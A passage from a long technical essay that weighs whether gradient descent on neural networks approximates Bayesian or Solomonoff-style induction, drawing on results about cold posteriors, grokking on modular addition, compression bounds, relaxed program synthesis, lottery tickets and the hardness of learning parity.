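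*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes the more modest claim that SGD with a constant step size first moves toward an optimum and then bounces around near it, and that with suitable settings the distribution of the points it visits there approximates the posterior. This describes how SGD behaves near the optimum it reached, but doesn't explain why it reached that one.

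Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, told AXRP that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to training by SGD. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland describes much of the field's work as testing how far the Bayesian predictions carry over to SGD. Murfet described one such test, which used transformers with about three million parameters. Training went through four or five distinct stages, most of them barely visible in the loss, much as the theory's account of phase transitions would suggest. Murfet thought it was still unclear whether the same holds for very large models.

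### When researchers train networks by Bayes' rule

If SGD succeeds because it approximates a draw from the posterior, then a Bayesian neural network with weights drawn accurately from the posterior should predict at least about as well as a network trained with SGD.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reports the opposite. The researchers sampled the posterior with a careful random walk, and its predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. The predictions improved significantly when they "cooled" the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. At T = 0.1, a setting of the weights that was ten times as probable as another becomes 10^10 times as probable. They found this cold posterior effect in, for example, a 20-layer network on CIFAR10.

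Cooling only the part of the posterior that comes from the data has the same effect as counting every example 1/T times. In the earlier example, the posterior moved from the simpler solution to the more accurate one at about 9,100 examples. At T = 0.1, it would move at about 910. So if cold posteriors are better, the best predictor relies more on accuracy and less on volume than Bayes' rule prescribes.

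However, a random walk may fail to represent the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) re-examines the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes much more computation. This method computes every gradient on the full data set and would sample the true posterior exactly if it ran forever. The researchers ran it on hundreds of Google's specialised AI chips. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the 2021 paper supports the view that the cold posterior effect could mainly be an artefact of inaccurate sampling.

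Even with that much computation, the sampler may not have covered the posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyses samples from three of these runs. On some kinds of corrupted images, accuracy differed by up to 8 per cent between runs, far more than between samples within any one run. This suggests that each run explored a different region of the posterior. Like gradient descent, a sampler that moves step by step has some trouble reaching distant solutions.

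Later work hasn't found a single cause for the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces it with any one of three factors alone: curated data, altered copies of the training images, or the choice of prior. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions that produce the effect are hard to identify, and that curation explains only part of it. The 2024 work argues that a cold posterior helps only when the Bayesian network underfits, meaning that it follows the training data less closely than it should.

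These results don't refute the volume argument, because a poor prior or a mistaken model of the noise could make the posterior predict badly even if simple functions had most of the volume. But they do mean that the success of networks trained by SGD can't support the argument by itself, since it isn't evidence that Bayesian networks generalise well. The two kinds of network can differ in practice, and nobody can sample the posterior of a large network well enough to compare them properly.

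### Volume and training time

Even if SGD chose functions exactly in proportion to their volume, we would still have to explain how it does so with so little computation. The obvious way to sample by volume is to draw settings at random until one fits, and the expected number of draws is 1 divided by the volume of the settings that fit. In the count of 30-bit programs, we would need about a thousand draws to find the rule that fixes 10 bits and about 34 million to find the one that fixes 25. For a rule that fixes 100 bits of a longer program, we would need 2^100 draws, the same factor 2^|p| as in Levin search.

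Ciphers show that SGD cannot match the Bayesian learner on some data. Suppose a network with a million parameters can compute one output bit of a cipher under a fixed key, and each parameter has to be correct to 10 binary digits. Such settings then have a volume of at least about 2^-10,000,000. By Bushnaq's bound, the Bayesian learner loses at most about ten million bits in total, apart from the small terms for ε and for the network's own imperfection. Over a billion examples, that averages to a hundredth of a bit per example, so the Bayesian learner predicts the cipher almost perfectly. If the cipher is secure, SGD can do no better than guess, and neither can any other fast learner.

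Conversely, SGD can quickly find solutions that occupy a tiny fraction of parameter space. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which networks memorised random labels for the CIFAR10 images in not much more time than they needed to learn the real ones. The training set has 50,000 images in ten classes, so there are 10^50,000 possible labellings, and an average one takes up at most 10^-50,000 of parameter space. SGD still found parameters that fit the random labels, so its search time does not depend on a solution's volume in the way that random sampling's does.

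## Evidence that trained networks learn compact procedures

A network that fits random labels has in effect stored a table of answers. The argument's third premise, that deep learning does something like universal induction, requires a network to do more than this when the data follow a rule. But a table and a rule can agree on every training example, so we can't tell from the training loss alone which one a network has learned. Researchers have to test the network on new cases or study its parameters, and they have done both thoroughly for one small task.

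### From a table to a rule

Modular addition works like a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs, or about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55.

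The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through them, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

The training included weight decay, which shrank every parameter by 0.1 per cent at each step. At that rate, a parameter that the gradient does nothing to maintain loses half its size in about 700 steps.

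Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by placing them on a circle and adding their angles. On a circle divided into 113 steps of about 3.19 degrees, 55 lies at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees. The sum is 401.4 degrees, or one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. Its middle layers combine the values for the two inputs using the identity

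cos(x + y) = cos x cos y - sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. The last layer scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a single circle with steps of 3.19 degrees, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. The network adds up the scores from five circles, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If all five circles count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about -2.

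A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum reduced the test loss to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. These interventions are strong evidence that the network relies on this procedure.

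Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier stages of training and measured the loss with only the five frequencies, and again without them.

| Passes | Phase | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | memorisation | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

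The rule therefore formed gradually over thousands of passes before it showed in the test results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which added a lot of noise to the rule's output until weight decay removed them.

### Why the network gave up the table

Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting), the networks in this experiment never made the switch. Weaker weight decay delayed it. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together.

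One explanation is that a table needs larger parameters for each additional pair it stores, while the rule needs the same parameter size however many pairs there are, so weight decay favours the rule once there are enough pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that this explanation correctly predicted two results. A network that has learned the rule can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate number of examples can end up only partly accurate on new ones. The review adds that researchers can induce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial parameters, and that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks.

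So the network learned the rule at least partly because people had added a penalty on parameter size to its training. In this task the shorter procedure also needed smaller parameters, but that may not be true of other tasks.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The network did replace a table with a rule that nobody had given it, but "add the numbers and take the remainder" is a much shorter rule than the network's sum of cosines at five frequencies. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports that transformers solve modular addition by either of two procedures, known as "Clock" and "Pizza".

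Choosing the shortest program that fits would also have required far fewer examples than the 3,830 the network was given. If a wrong program's answers are more or less random, each example eliminates all but one in 113 of the wrong programs that remain. After 30 examples, fewer than one wrong program of up to 200 bits would be left on average.

Gradient descent may not even have used less computation than program search would have. The network had roughly 226,000 parameters, so by the formula for training compute, 14,000 passes took about 2 × 10^14 operations. Suppose the reference machine has instructions for addition and remainder, as ordinary processors do, and the rule can be written in 25 bits. If checking it on 30 examples takes about 2^10 steps, Levin search finds it in phase 35, after about 2 × 10^12 steps, a hundredth of the network's total. On a machine without these instructions,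 the rule might take 20 more bits, and the search would then take about 10,000 times as many steps as the training took operations. The best-understood case of a network learning a program is therefore poor evidence that gradient descent can find programs with less computation than search. Good evidence would require a network to learn a rule too long for search to find on any reasonable machine.

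### Short descriptions of large networks

For larger networks, researchers can ask whether the trained network has a short description, even if they don't understand how it works. A short description limits how badly the network can do on new cases. Suppose we fix a code for describing functions before seeing the data, and a function h with a description of |h| bits fits m random examples perfectly. As with the 41-bit rule above, a function with an error rate above ε passes this test with a probability below e^(-εm). If we allow each function a share 2^-|h| of a total failure probability δ, we get

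error ≤ (|h| × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

This resembles the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, with 2^-|h| in place of the probability that a random network fits the data.

We can apply the bound to the modular-addition task with δ = 0.01, treating the training pairs as independent random draws. Storing 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits, which gives an error bound of 4.7, uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the rule and its five frequencies take 1,000 bits, the error is at most 18 per cent. The raw parameters, at 32 bits each, take more than seven million bits, so the bound is useless until someone finds a shorter description.

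In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first bounds of this kind to beat random guessing for language models. They confined training to a small number of directions in parameter space, which made the trained model highly compressible. Larger models compressed better than smaller ones. A follow-up in 2024 treated single tokens instead of whole documents as examples, and extended the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters.

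These results show that language models do more than memorise their training text. But the bound only requires |h| to be small compared with m. With ten billion examples, even a billion-bit description limits the error to about 7 per cent in the simple case above. A description that long could list a very large number of separate facts and habits.

In a paper on Sterkenburg's list, Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks and real-world data are both biased toward low complexity. They found that even language models with random parameters tend to generate low-complexity sequences, and that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields. This suggests that the bias isn't specific to one kind of data, but as with the earlier experiments on volume, it may not be a bias toward short programs in general.

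### How much structure a limited learner can extract

A short description of a network doesn't tell us how much of the regularity in its data the network has captured. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of the regularity available to a learner with limited compute. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, both generate random samples and calculate the probability of any given data. Among these they choose the program with the smallest value of

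|P| + average of log2(1/P(X)),

where X is the random data set. The first term is the cost of describing the program, and the second is the cost of encoding the data with its help. For the chosen program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity of the data and the second the time-bounded entropy. The epiplexity measures structure that a program with this time limit can use. The time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to it.

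For n tosses of a fair coin, the entropy is n bits and the epiplexity is a small constant. For a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, both are small. A short, fast program can produce the output of a secure pseudorandom generator once we know the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time programs, the output's time-bounded entropy is within a few bits of the maximum, apart from a negligible term, and its epiplexity is nearly constant. By this measure, the cipher stream from earlier contains almost no structure that a fast learner can extract.

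The theory guarantees very little structure in any data. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the number of bits. For 10^12 bits, log2 n is only about 40. They note that this is far from the growth they see with some natural data.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks because nobody can search all programs. One estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, the same calculation that gave 24 billion bits for the ten-billion-parameter network above. The other, requential coding, trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions during training. For each compute budget, they vary the network's size and the amount of training data to find the shortest total description. The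 loss-curve method usually gives higher values, but the two methods often rank data sets similarly. They report that the epiplexity of a typical data set is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content, and that higher epiplexity is associated with better performance on new kinds of tasks.

These estimates can't show whether the third premise is true, because they only measure what networks extract. A different program with the same time limit might be much shorter or predict much better, and the estimates would not reveal it.

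The paper also gives examples in which learners with limited compute behave unlike Solomonoff induction. A program that prints a text needs only a few more instructions to print it backwards, so reversing the text hardly changes its Kolmogorov complexity. But language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.

Another example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. A learner with unlimited compute can predict the grid by running the rules. A learner without enough time for that can do better by recognising the moving shapes that form and learning how they interact, which takes a longer program. The speed priors would rarely favour the longer program. Under S_Kt, a program that is 1,000 bits shorter has more weight unless it takes over 2^1000 times as long. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each prediction,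 so it may have to learn something much longer than the program that generated the data.

### Programs or fitted curves

Sceptics can accept the modular-addition result and still think that large networks mostly fit curves, adjusting a flexible function until it passes close to the data. Nanda and colleagues note that their network was small and solved a simple task with a single circuit, and that analysing it took considerable manual effort. Larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

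Furman concedes that such complete explanations are rare, but he doesn't think this refutes his view. He compares interpretability researchers to neuroscientists who study a games console by probing the transistors in its processor. Their measurements would look like a mess even though the processor runs programs. The analogy shows that messy measurements don't rule out a program, but it isn't evidence that a network contains one, since a network without any program-like structure could look just as messy.

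Furman's main argument against curve fitting is that if all we know about a function is that it is smooth, the number of parameters we need to approximate it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and limits only on the function's slopes, an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10^100 parameters. Networks handle photographs with far more inputs than that, so the functions they learn must have some further structure. He thinks this structure is composition, in which complicated operations are built from simple ones, as in a program. A network of moderate size can represent any function that a small circuit computes.

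The argument rules out smoothness alone as an explanation. It doesn't show that the structure is compositional, because photographs might instead vary in relatively few ways, and Furman grants that the structure could be of another kind. The argument is also about what networks can represent, and ciphers show that a network may be able to represent a function that no fast training method can find.

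Furman also notes that the same network can memorise random labels and generalise from real ones. He explains that training finds a short program when one exists and a long one otherwise. But the nearest-neighbour method, which is much simpler, can do both without learning any compact procedure. It stores every training example and gives a new case the label of the most similar stored one, so it fits random labels perfectly, and it often does well on real ones. The ability to memorise isn't evidence against the third premise either, since Solomonoff induction also keeps programs that list random labels.

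*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of explanation that the researchers expect to emerge, a "learning mechanics" that predicts overall statistics of training and performance. They think it will complement research into how networks work internally. If they are right, we may be able to explain much of deep learning without deciding whether each network contains a program.

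Some of the dispute was about Furman's description of deep learning as a tractable form of "program synthesis". A reader with a background in that field objected that the term is about sixty years old and covers methods Furman wanted to exclude, such as enumerating programs. Practitioners also tend to restrict the space of programs to suit the problem, whereas Furman meant a general-purpose method that builds up a program without trying them all. When the reader substituted "Solomonoff induction", the claim seemed almost obvious, though the reader expected networks to find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest. That expectation is close to the looser reading of the third premise, which doesn't require a hidden insight.

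### What counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg's objection would apply even if networks clearly favoured simple rules. He argues that calling a practical method an approximation of Solomonoff induction is meaningless, because every computable method approximates it for some choice of reference machine.

For any network, we can build a universal machine on which approximate Solomonoff induction makes the network's predictions. If a program begins with 0, the machine trains the network and outputs its predictions. It runs any other program only if a million 1s come first. The machine is still universal because this prefix adds a fixed number of bits to each of those programs. If we approximate Solomonoff induction by leaving out all programs longer than a million bits, only the network remains. The same construction works for a method that predicts badly.

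Simplicity bias has a similar problem. Any predictor defines a code, as in prequential coding, and data to which the predictor assigns high probability always have short descriptions in that code. Calling a predictor biased towards simplicity is therefore uninformative unless we say how simplicity is measured.

Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They found the same preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity that Valle Pérez and colleagues had found, and noted its resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but sees no reason to treat this preference as a stand-in for a universal one. Any approximation of M that a computer can run loses M's distinctive guarantee, so that guarantee can't explain why a network works well. He thinks researchers should ask which data suit the network's preferences.

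He is right about the guarantee. The choice of machine is less of a problem if we fix an ordinary one, such as a common processor, before looking at any network. Experiments could then refute the claim that networks learn rules of L bits using numbers of examples and training steps that are polynomial in L. But Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to choose that machine, and the claim needs its own evidence.

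So far, the evidence supports only a loose resemblance between trained networks and universal induction. Networks can discover rules, and large ones capture regularities that carry over to new text. But in the case researchers understand best, the network needed over a hundred times as many examples as a search for the shortest program would, and it learned a longer rule. If one-way functions exist, the claim about rules of L bits is false for rules in general, because ciphers have short rules. To explain why training succeeds on some short rules and fails on others, we need to examine what information the gradient provides during training.

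## What a gradient adds to trial and error

When Levin search runs a program and gets the wrong output, it discards that program and moves on to the next. It treats an output with one wrong bit the same as one that is wrong throughout. Gradient descent uses information about how each parameter affects the error. This information is the most obvious candidate for the insight that, according to the argument, we lack.

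### The price of a gradient

The direct way to find the gradient is to change each parameter slightly in turn, run the network again and measure how the loss changes. With a billion parameters, this takes about a billion runs. Each run needs about two operations per parameter, so the gradient for a single token would take 2 × 10^18 operations, or 63 years at a billion operations a second.

Reverse-mode differentiation, which practitioners call backpropagation when they apply it to networks, finds all the slopes with one run forwards and one backwards. Take a network with two parameters that computes u = w1 × x and then v = w2 × u, with the loss (y - v)^2. If x = 1, y = 10, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, then u = 2, v = 6 and the loss is 16. We start at the loss and work back:

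- slope for v: -2 × (10 - 6) = -8
- slope for w2: -8 × u = -16
- slope for u: -8 × w2 = -24
- slope for w1: -24 × x = -24

We can check the last one by raising w1 to 2.001. Then v is 6.003 and the loss is about 15.976, a drop of 0.024, which is 24 times the change in w1.

Each multiplication in the forward run leads to two in the backward run, one for the slope of the parameter and one for the slope of the value it multiplied. These account for the four extra operations per parameter in the formula for training compute. With a billion parameters, the two runs together take 6 × 10^9 operations, or six seconds on the same computer. That is three times as much as the forward run alone, and the factor is the same for any number of parameters. The main drawback is memory, because the computer has to store intermediate values such as u for the backward run.

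A gradient is computed from the same examples that a program search has, so it adds no information about the data, but it lets training use that information with little computation. Trial and error can also work with continuous parameters, by changing them all at random and keeping the changes that help. But with a billion parameters, a small random step typically changes the loss by only about 1/32,000 as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it raises the loss.

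*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) compared these methods on programs with missing constants, using a differentiable interpreter for the programming language Scheme. On six small programs with one to three constants each, gradient descent succeeded in all 60 runs. The method of separate small changes succeeded in 50 and took 12.5 to 534 times as long. An evolution strategy, which makes random changes and keeps the best, succeeded in 27. The gap was wider in a model of the El Niño climate cycle with 58 to 611 unknown parameters, where gradient methods fitted the temperature data and a gradient-free search failed at every size.

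In these comparisons, the structure of each program was fixed and only the numbers in it had to be found. A gradient shows how the error changes as those numbers change, but there is no gradient for a discrete choice such as whether to add or multiply.

### Halfway between two programs

*Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) points out that it makes no sense to ask which program lies halfway between x + x and x × x. Researchers can still apply gradient descent to programs by using a relaxation, which replaces each choice with probabilities. Suppose the program is x + x with probability p and x × x with probability 1 - p. For x = 3, it outputs 6 with probability p and 9 otherwise. If the right answer is 6, the log loss is -log2 p, which falls smoothly as p rises, so gradient descent moves p towards 1. At the end, we keep the more probable option, which gives us an ordinary program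 again.

If continuity were what program search lacked, gradient descent on relaxed programs should beat discrete search. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) tested this by comparing gradient descent with three discrete solvers. It introduced a language for describing a kind of machine and a programming task once, so that all four methods could be given exactly the same problem. Two of the discrete solvers were general tools, one for logical constraints and one for integer equations. The third, Sketch, fills the gaps in unfinished programs.

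The comparison covered twelve tasks on four kinds of machine, and most tasks were specified by only five examples. Each solver got one run of at most four hours, with no tuning. For most tasks, gradient descent got 2,400 runs, from 20 random starting points under each of 120 settings. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Possible programs | Gradient runs that succeeded, all settings | Same, best setting | Time for Sketch |
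|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | 10^4 | 51% | 100% | 3 s |
| Turing machine: subtract 1 | 10^9 | 2% | 25% | 3 s |
| Assembly code: array access | 10^13 | 16% | 90% | 4 s |
| Logic circuit: full adder | 10^13 | none | none | 4 s |
| Assembly code: subtract 1 | 10^20 | none | none | 69 s |
| Logic circuit: 2-bit adder | 10^22 | none | none | 355 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, the other two solvers solved eight each, and gradient descent succeeded at least once on six. When Gaunt and colleagues let gradient descent run five times as long on the full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, 3 of the 2,400 runs succeeded. Even by their lowest figure for the time per run, each success took about three days of computing, while the constraint solver needed 1.9 seconds.

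The solvers can rule out many programs at once. If the first two gates already contradict one of the examples, a constraint solver can discard every circuit that begins with those gates. A failure in a discrete search can therefore also provide more information than the fact that it failed, but this didn't remove the exponential growth. None of the four methods found a program to merge two sorted lists, a task with about 10^103 possible programs, even after 40 hours.

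### Where gradient descent got stuck

Gaunt and colleagues built a puzzle to show what goes wrong. K unknown bits form a ring. We know that one of them is 0 and that every bit equals its neighbours, so we can work out in one pass round the ring that they are all 0.

In the relaxed puzzle, each bit has a probability of being 1. Suppose that one stretch of the ring has settled on 1 and the rest on 0. A bit on the border has a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right. If it is 1 with probability q, it agrees with the left neighbour with probability 1 - q and with the right one with probability q. The log loss for the two is

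-log2(1 - q) - log2 q,

which is lowest at q = 1/2. The border bit therefore stays at 1/2, and changing any single bit inside the stretch doesn't lower the loss either. The whole stretch would have to flip together, but no small step leads there.

A ring of K bits has at least 2^((K-1)/2) such traps, which is more than 10^19 for 128 bits. Plain gradient descent from random starting points solved all the 4-bit rings, 53 per cent of the 8-bit rings, 14 per cent of the 16-bit rings and none of the 32-bit rings. With random noise added to the gradient, along with other refinements, the best settings solved most of the 32-bit and 64-bit rings, but no settings solved the 128-bit rings.

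So even with a slope at every point, following the slopes may not lead to a good solution. In relaxed programs it often doesn't, because several choices have to change together before the output improves.

### Later attempts with relaxed programs

Ten years later, the same difficulty remains in Sheneman's interpreter. With the choice of operations relaxed as well, gradient descent recovered only 10.8 per cent of the answers, although there were just 64 combinations. Conditions are also a problem. In a program that computes b × x if x is less than a, and c × x otherwise, a tiny change to a usually doesn't change the output, so the slope with respect to a is zero and gradient descent can't learn its value.

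Gradient descent can also guide a discrete search rather than replace it. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) uses a discrete search to build a program's structure piece by piece. At each stage, gradient descent trains a neural network to stand in for the unfinished part. How well the result fits the data shows whether the partial program is worth extending.

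The best recent result comes from a system that learns its own programming language. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained one network to translate examples into a sequence of tokens and another to execute them in order. Given a new task, the first network guesses a program. Gradient descent then improves the guess, using a relaxation that starts smooth and gradually restricts each position to a single token.

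In one test, the system had seen lists shifted left by one to five places and had to learn shifts of six to ten. Its first guess was never right, and sampling many guesses raised the success rate to 10 per cent. With gradient descent, the rate was 99 per cent, and on two other tests of new combinations it was 100 and 91 per cent. The learned language had one token for a one-place shift and another for a two-place shift, and the system wrote an eight-place shift as four of the first and two of the second.

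This shows that gradient descent can find discrete programs when the language suits it. But Macfarlane and colleagues obtained that language by training on about 51 million similar tasks. With that language, blind search would also take little compute in this example, because there are only 126 sequences of up to six of those two tokens. The programs can't contain conditions. The researchers name the compute the search needs as a main obstacle to harder tasks, and they expect that gradients may vanish or explode in longer programs.

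### Spare parts

Gaunt and colleagues did find that spare gates and wires helped gradient descent. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1, takes at least two gates and two wires in their circuit language. With that minimum, gradient descent had 14 independent numbers to adjust, and 36 per cent of the runs found the solution. With a third gate and a third wire, it had 30 numbers to adjust, and 60 per cent of the runs succeeded. Spare gates and wires also helped with the full adder, without any clear increase in the expected time to a solution, but they slowed the discrete solver down.

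A common explanation is that a point is a trap only if the loss rises in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of directions grows. If each direction had an independent even chance of leading uphill, a flat point would be a trap with probability 2^-14 in the smaller problem and 2^-30 in the larger. The 40 per cent failure rate shows that real directions are far from independent, but extra dimensions can still turn a trap into a saddle, where the loss falls in at least one direction.

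Gaunt and colleagues also asked why an earlier system by Karol Kurach and colleagues had learned programs that theirs could not. That system executes all its instructions at every step, while a neural network controls how they are connected. Gaunt's group speculated that this redundancy lets several hypotheses develop side by side without disturbing one another. But it may also make it harder to generalise from few examples. *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (2016) reports that models which store an explicit program could generalise from five examples, whereas a model controlled by a neural network could not.

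Today's networks have far more spare parts than these circuits. Deep learning researchers call this overparameterisation, and it is the basis for the claim in the forum discussion above that a wide network searches all smaller circuits at once.

### One slope for 10^30 paths

The claim is partly right. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units each has 1,000^10 = 10^30 paths from the first layer to the last, because each path passes through one unit per layer. Changing a parameter affects the output through every path that contains it. Backpropagation adds up these effects exactly in about 50 million operations, because it reuses the intermediate results that the paths share.

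However, the gradient gives only the sum of a parameter's effects on all the subnetworks that use it. If increasing a parameter would improve half of those subnetworks and harm the other half equally, the slope for that parameter is zero, even if one of those subnetworks is nearly perfect. For some targets, such as parity, almost all of these effects cancel.

Experiments show that large networks contain small ones that train well on their own. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, deleted the parameters with the smallest final values, reset the rest to their initial values, and trained the remaining subnetworks. Subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the original parameters often matched the full network's accuracy in about as many training steps. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and less well when given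 new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks winning tickets because a large network holds many combinations of connections and starting values and, by chance, some of them train well.

But the method for finding the winning tickets required training the full network first, usually several times. The experiment shows that a small network could have learned the task, but not that training compared the tickets with one another or that they can be found with less computation.

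Eran Malach and colleagues proved a stronger statement in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). Without any training, a sufficiently large network with random parameters contains a subnetwork that closely imitates any given smaller network. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the smaller network has 1,000 parameters between -1 and 1, and we want to match each to within 0.01. A random number from that range is close enough about 1 per cent of the time. If we draw 1,200 random candidates for each parameter, the chance that all 1,000 have a match is more than 99 per cent. We then keep one match for each parameter and delete the other candidates.

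The difficulty is now knowing what to delete. Choosing one of 1,200 candidates takes about 10 bits, so the whole pattern of deletions takes about 10,000 bits. Writing down the 1,000 parameters to the same precision would take fewer than 7,000 bits. Using the large network therefore replaces a search for parameters with a search for deletions that is no smaller.

### What is proved about very wide networks

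Mathematicians can prove that gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero if the network is wide enough. The key is that the parameters of such a network hardly need to move, as Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler observed in a 2018 paper.

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, whose output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by √m. Suppose that training has to change the output by 1. If all the units adjust together, each outgoing parameter has to change by only about 1/√m. With a million units this is 0.001, compared with starting values of around 1. The slopes then stay almost the same throughout training, and the network behaves like the formula

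f_w(x) ≈ f_start(x) + sum over all parameters of (change in the parameter × its slope at the start).

This formula only multiplies each change by a constant, so the squared error is shaped like a bowl, with no dips above its lowest level. As long as the slopes for the different examples differ enough from one another, each step removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error. If that share is 1 per cent, less than 0.005 per cent of the error is left after 1,000 steps.

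Simon Du and colleagues fully proved this in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem requires a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would require 10^18 units, even before the theorem's other factors. Later proofs require much less width, but it usually still depends on the number of examples.

The theorem gives only limited support to the case for a hidden insight. It applies to random labels as well as real ones, so it guarantees a fit to the training data but not correct predictions on new cases. And because the slopes are fixed at the start, training can only combine functions determined by the random starting values. The hidden units respond to inputs almost exactly as they did before training, which is why researchers call this "lazy" training.

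The network that learned modular addition was not lazy in this sense. Training rearranged its random representation of the numbers into circles, and the procedure it learned depends on those circles. So the proof covers a kind of training that doesn't produce the learned procedures that led people to compare networks to programs.

### Small networks are hard to train

The guarantee for wide networks may also seem to contradict an older result. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of parameters fits a given list of labelled examples. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can do this for every list.

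The two results are about different questions. Blum and Rivest asked whether three units are enough to fit the given examples. A very wide network can fit them even if three units are not enough, so training it successfully doesn't settle their question. Similarly, we can immediately write a program that lists any given data, but the shortest program that outputs the data is hard to find.

Blum and Rivest themselves noted that the problems that make their network hard to train become easier with a more powerful representation. The spare gates in the circuit experiments had a similar effect. Blum and Rivest's theorem is also about the worst case, and the lists of examples that make the problem hard need not resemble anything people want a network to learn.

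Making the network wider doesn't avoid the cryptographic results in the same way, because Kearns and Valiant's theorem also applies to learners that use a network much larger than the circuit that produced the data.

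## Parity: short rules that gradient descent cannot find cheaply

Parity can show where gradient descent in particular falls short, because a textbook method learns it quickly, while a network trained in the usual way often doesn't learn it at all. Ciphers can't show this, because no fast learner can learn them. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses parity to test explanations of why training works. A network can express parity perfectly, so an explanation that covers every function the network can express would wrongly predict that training reliably learns parity.

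A parity function has a hidden set of input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. With n input bits there are 2^n possible sets, so specifying one takes n bits. A program for the function needs only those n bits and a short loop that counts the 1s in the set. Each random example rules out half of the remaining wrong sets on average, so after n + 10 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is below one in a thousand.

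### No credit for a nearly correct set

If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as -1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. When we multiply the parities of two different sets, any bit in both sets appears twice and cancels out, since (-1) × (-1) = 1. This leaves the parity of the bits that are in only one of the sets, which is +1 on half of all inputs and -1 on the other half. The product is +1 when the two parities agree and -1 when they differ, so they agree on exactly half of all inputs.

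For example, the parity of bits 1 to 15 and the parity of bits 1 to 14 agree exactly when bit 15 is 0. A learner that has found 14 of the 15 bits is right half the time, no better than guessing.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

The same fact limits what a gradient can reveal. Let h be the target parity and let the loss be half the average of (f_w(x) - h(x))^2 over all inputs. Write g_j(x) for the slope of the network's output with respect to parameter j. Then the slope of the loss is

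average of f_w(x) × g_j(x) - average of h(x) × g_j(x).

The first average is the same for every target, so the slope depends on h only through the second average, the correlation between h and g_j.

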